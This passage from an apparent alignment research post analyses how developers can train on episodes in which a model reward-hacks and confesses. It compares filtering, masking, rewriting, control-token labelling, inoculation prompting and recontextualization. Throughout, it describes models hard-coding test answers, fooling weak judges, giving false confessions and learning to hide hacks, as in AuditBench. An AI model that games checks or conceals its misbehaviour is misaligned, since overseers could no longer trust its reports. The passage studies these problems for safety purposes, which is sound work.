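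This suggests that a developer who masks hacks can expect only modest benefits. The model made the admission in a self-flagged episode without any extra training, so imitating it should help preserve the habit of disclosure but probably won't extend it to hacks the model hides. In distillation, the hacks come from a teacher, and the student might learn more from them, as GPT-4.1 did from mistakes that weren't its own. Masking the hacks would then be especially important, because GPT-4.1 also learned to make those mistakes.

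### Whether an honesty reward offsets deletion

A developer might keep deleting confessed episodes and rely on a separate reward to maintain honesty, such as the one in OpenAI's confession scheme. In each confession, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all test episodes, *m*(1 − *d*), not just the misbehaving ones. If the model misbehaved in half the episodes, *d* would be about 91%, but if it misbehaved in a fifth, *d* would be 78%.

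The scheme relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a coding problem on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance, so the hack earns more reward on average. A false confession might fool its judge half the time, but a model that has rigged a test can show how it did so. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one.

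They tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting the required number in brackets after each sentence. The same weak judge scored the confessions. As training went on, the judge missed more of the bad answers, while the model came to confess to nearly all of them.

A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post objected that honesty stops being the easiest option once a model can predict what its judge would notice. The model could then confess only the faults a human would find by looking at the answer. Checking such a confession would be as hard as checking the original work.

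A researcher from the Anthropic group also doubted that the training had made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and nothing in the training tasks gave the model a reason to lie in its confessions. The improvement might instead come from more thorough reports. The researcher had first suspected that the model had learned the confession judge's preferences. The OpenAI team replied that the training judge rated general accuracy, while a different judge, used for evaluation, checked whether the report mentioned one specific misbehaviour. The researcher accepted this and dropped that explanation.

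The OpenAI team found no intentional omissions among the trained model's missed confessions, which all seemed to come from confusion or ambiguity. At the researcher's suggestion, the team ran the same check on the model before confession training and again found none. This is reassuring about the model, but it also supports the researcher's doubt, because training can't reduce a kind of lie the model wasn't telling. The team still thinks honesty may have improved, citing the word-count experiment, in which the model confessed to a hack it had learned during training. The team didn't repeat that experiment without confession training, but it expects that confession accuracy would then have stayed flat, while the researcher thinks it might have risen anyway.

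An independent replication with the much smaller Qwen3-8B gives some support to the thoroughness explanation. When a prompt made untrained models number every word before reporting, most of their false confessions disappeared. The trained model also stayed honest when prompts stressed confidence or warned that failed answers would count against it. But when a prompt ordered it to claim full compliance, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had failed.

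None of these tests included a filter that deletes confessed episodes, so they don't show whether the reward could offset its effect. As a rough estimate from the toy model, deletion pushes disclosure down by *m* · *d*(1 − *d*). A reward of size *c* for confessing a hack, applied only to the confession, pushes disclosure up by *c* · *m* · *d*(1 − *d*). With *c* = 1 and equal learning rates, the two cancel on the first step, and the combined effect is the same as masking.

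Filtering's downward push on disclosure and the RL reward's upward push may not cancel in practice, because SFT and RL are separate stages. If the developer filters first, the misbehaviour rate falls to 2.2%, and the disclosure rate might fall to 1%. The upward push at the start of RL would then be more than 70 times weaker than in the original model, because there would be very few confessions to reinforce. The reward also applies only to the requested report, so it may not bring back admissions that the model previously volunteered in its reasoning or closing messages.

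A developer can avoid much of the problem by using confessions to choose which episodes to delete, but leaving all confessions out of the SFT data. Then the filter puts no direct pressure on how the model writes confessions. In the toy model, this gives the same result as masking, a misbehaviour rate of 2.2% with 80% disclosure. It also shares masking's weakness, which is that the remaining hacks may be of a type the model doesn't confess.

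### Rewriting the episode

The best evidence for rewriting comes from Anthropic's work on ethical dilemmas, where training on responses that explained the assistant's values worked much better than training on transcripts only filtered for good conduct. Those responses were newly sampled, not rewritten, but Kutasov and colleagues also tested rewriting existing responses on a separate dataset in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma.

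Researchers generated a first response under instructions to follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Claude then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that part better. A model trained on the rewritten responses misbehaved in about 1% of test cases. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% before training. The dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

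This shows that the quality of a response can matter far more than whether it passes a filter. Kutasov and colleagues were improving advice that was already acceptable, not repairing hacks, and they didn't measure admissions, so we can't tell from this result what happens to disclosure.

The effect on disclosure depends on which part of the episode the developer rewrites. The obvious edit replaces the hack with an honest attempt. If the developer does this to all 800 disclosed hacks in the running example, the dataset keeps its 10,000 episodes, including the 200 silent hacks. The misbehaviour rate is then 2.0% and the disclosure rate is zero, almost the same as after deletion. The additional honest work may be valuable, but this edit selects against disclosure as strongly as deletion does.

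Tidying the text while leaving the actions unchanged is much worse. If the developer cuts the admissions because they look unprofessional, all 1,000 hacks stay in the data and none is disclosed. *AuditBench* deliberately used this sort of edit to train models that hide their behaviour.

A more promising edit adds admissions to silent hacks. It requires an independent detector, though not a perfect one. Suppose the detector finds 120 of the 200 silent hacks. The developer writes a truthful closing message for each, and masks the hack in these episodes and in the 800 disclosed ones. In the toy model, the misbehaviour rate falls to 0.9%, the disclosure rate rises to 92%, and silent misbehaviour falls below 0.1% of episodes. Unlike plain masking, this trains the model to disclose in cases where it had stayed silent, which is where the Anthropic group's results suggest that self-report training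 works.

Nobody seems to have tested adding admissions to episodes that contain hacks, and an added admission may not match what the model believed. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on very hard questions to which it consistently gave the same wrong answer, so it apparently believed that answer. When the training data had it admit that the answer was wrong, most of the gain in honesty disappeared. When the data had it stand by the wrong answer and reject the right one, much of the gain returned. Whether the report matched the model's belief mattered more than whether it was true. A confession of cheating would contradict the belief of an agent that had merely misread the specification, so the developer should add admissions only where there is evidence in the action log that the agent knew it was cheating.

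### Labelling with a control token

The developer can also leave the episode unchanged and label it. *Conditional training* puts a *control token*, a special symbol in the model's vocabulary, before each piece of text to mark it as good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds, and the developer later puts the "good" token in the prompt to request only the good kind.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional training with filtering and several other methods. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the score determined which token labelled the sentence. With conditional training, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training. Conditional training had the best overall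 trade-off of the methods tested between reducing bad text and preserving general ability, although filtering was better at producing code that followed a style guide. Labelling each sentence or line worked much better than labelling whole documents.

This success doesn't carry over to labels based on admissions. Under the good label, a model that fits the data exactly will behave as if it had been trained only on the episodes with that label. If episodes get the bad label for containing a disclosure, the model will hack in 2.2% of episodes under the good label and disclose none of those hacks. It has learned to admit hacks, but only under the bad label, and the developer never runs it under that label. Korbak and colleagues avoided this problem because their classifier scored the toxic text itself. For hacks, the label should come from a detector that judges the actions, such as a blinded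 one.

Labelling the hack as bad and the admission as good doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the training data, every admission follows a hack labelled bad, while every undetected hack is labelled good and has no admission after it. A model that is run with the good label throughout could therefore learn not to mention its hacks. Masking avoids this because the model sees no label on the hack.

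A label can also let a model learn from bad material without producing it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) used a token to mark hazardous biology in the training text, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse them without it. The token was excluded from the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. Without the token, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its score on general subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training only on refusals lowered the general score to 47.9%, because the model refused too many harmless questions. The study concerns dangerous knowledge, not misconduct, but it suggests that a model might distinguish hacks from honest work better if it has seen both.

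### Labelling with a prompt

*Inoculation prompting* uses an ordinary instruction as the label. During training, the developer adds a prompt requesting the bad behaviour in the data, then leaves the prompt out at deployment. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the request and to show it less without the prompt. Anthropic has used the method to train some Claude models.

Two papers from 2025 are titled *Inoculation Prompting*, after the method. The one that tested reward hacking notes that the developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and that the protection may weaken as training continues. The one that tested insecure code found that the model had still learned the bad behaviour, and that a prompt as simple as "You are evil" brought it back.

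Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to close that route. They trained a new token to stand for the bad behaviour, used it as the label during fine-tuning, and removed it before deployment so that no user could type it. One of their tests is close to the hacking considered here, since it measured how often three models hard-coded answers to programming problems:

| Label during training | Hard-coding without the label | Hard-coding when a user requests it |
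|---|---|---|
| None | 87–99% | 94–98% |
| English prompt | 5–6% | 76–81% |
| New token, removed afterwards | 4–6% | 10–74% |

Both labels almost eliminated hard-coding in normal use. The new token made hard-coding harder to bring back in two of the three models but had little effect in the third. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of removing it.

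O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a model the meaning of such a token before fine-tuning, using documents about AIs that misbehave only when the token is present. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave risky advice in 21% of answers instead of 49%. An ordinary inoculation prompt worked better, and the token's benefit didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

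These studies also tested whether a good trait in the labelled data persists without the label, as a developer would want admissions to. O'Brien and colleagues found that writing styles, such as answering in German, carried over to some extent. Africa and Holmes wanted their models to keep giving historical background, so they included it in both the labelled and unlabelled examples. Admissions are harder to preserve this way, because an honest episode contains no hack to admit. The model might associate both the hack and the admission with the label, and none of these experiments tested whether this happens.

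Labelling only the self-flagged episodes would leave the silent hacks unlabelled, with the same result as the control token. It is better to put the prompt on every episode from an environment where the model has admitted a hack, so that it covers the silent hacks too. As with repairs, one admission per loophole is enough. The developer no longer has to guess the behaviour in advance, because the model has described it.

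### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

*Recontextualization* extends the idea to data that the model generates itself. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, sampled answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, such as one telling the model to be honest. They scored the answers as usual, then trained the model on them under a more permissive prompt, such as one telling it to lie. Good answers then teach the model to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour. If some of the answers are still bad, the model learns them as behaviour that the prompt allowed.

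In one experiment, a reward model favoured lies that a detector had missed. When the detector caught only 70% of lies, recontextualization produced less deception than ordinary RL. When it caught 95%, ordinary RL did slightly better, reducing deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization. Recontextualization is therefore most useful when much of the misbehaviour goes undetected, which is also when developers are most tempted to use a disclosure-based filter.

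Recontextualization changes every episode's prompt in the same way, whether or not the model disclosed anything, so it doesn't select against admissions the way a filter does. But after this training, the model followed instructions somewhat less well in some tests, perhaps because it had trained on many honest answers to prompts with instructions to lie.

The effect of changing the prompt between sampling and training depends heavily on the direction of the change. When Azarbal and colleagues encouraged misbehaviour during sampling and removed the encouragement for training, GPT-4o-mini learned to hack even though every answer it trained on was correctly labelled as honest. Using the same prompt at both stages also increased hacking in a test where the reward was easy to game.

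The simplest way for a developer to collect more examples of disclosure is to tell a model to hack, ask it to report what it did, and remove the instruction so that the episode looks natural. Even if the developer masks the hacks, this could accidentally teach the model to focus on the tests, because any honest episodes were also sampled under that instruction. Keeping the instruction in the training prompt avoids this problem. So does sampling from tasks with faulty tests, because a model can hack those without being told to.
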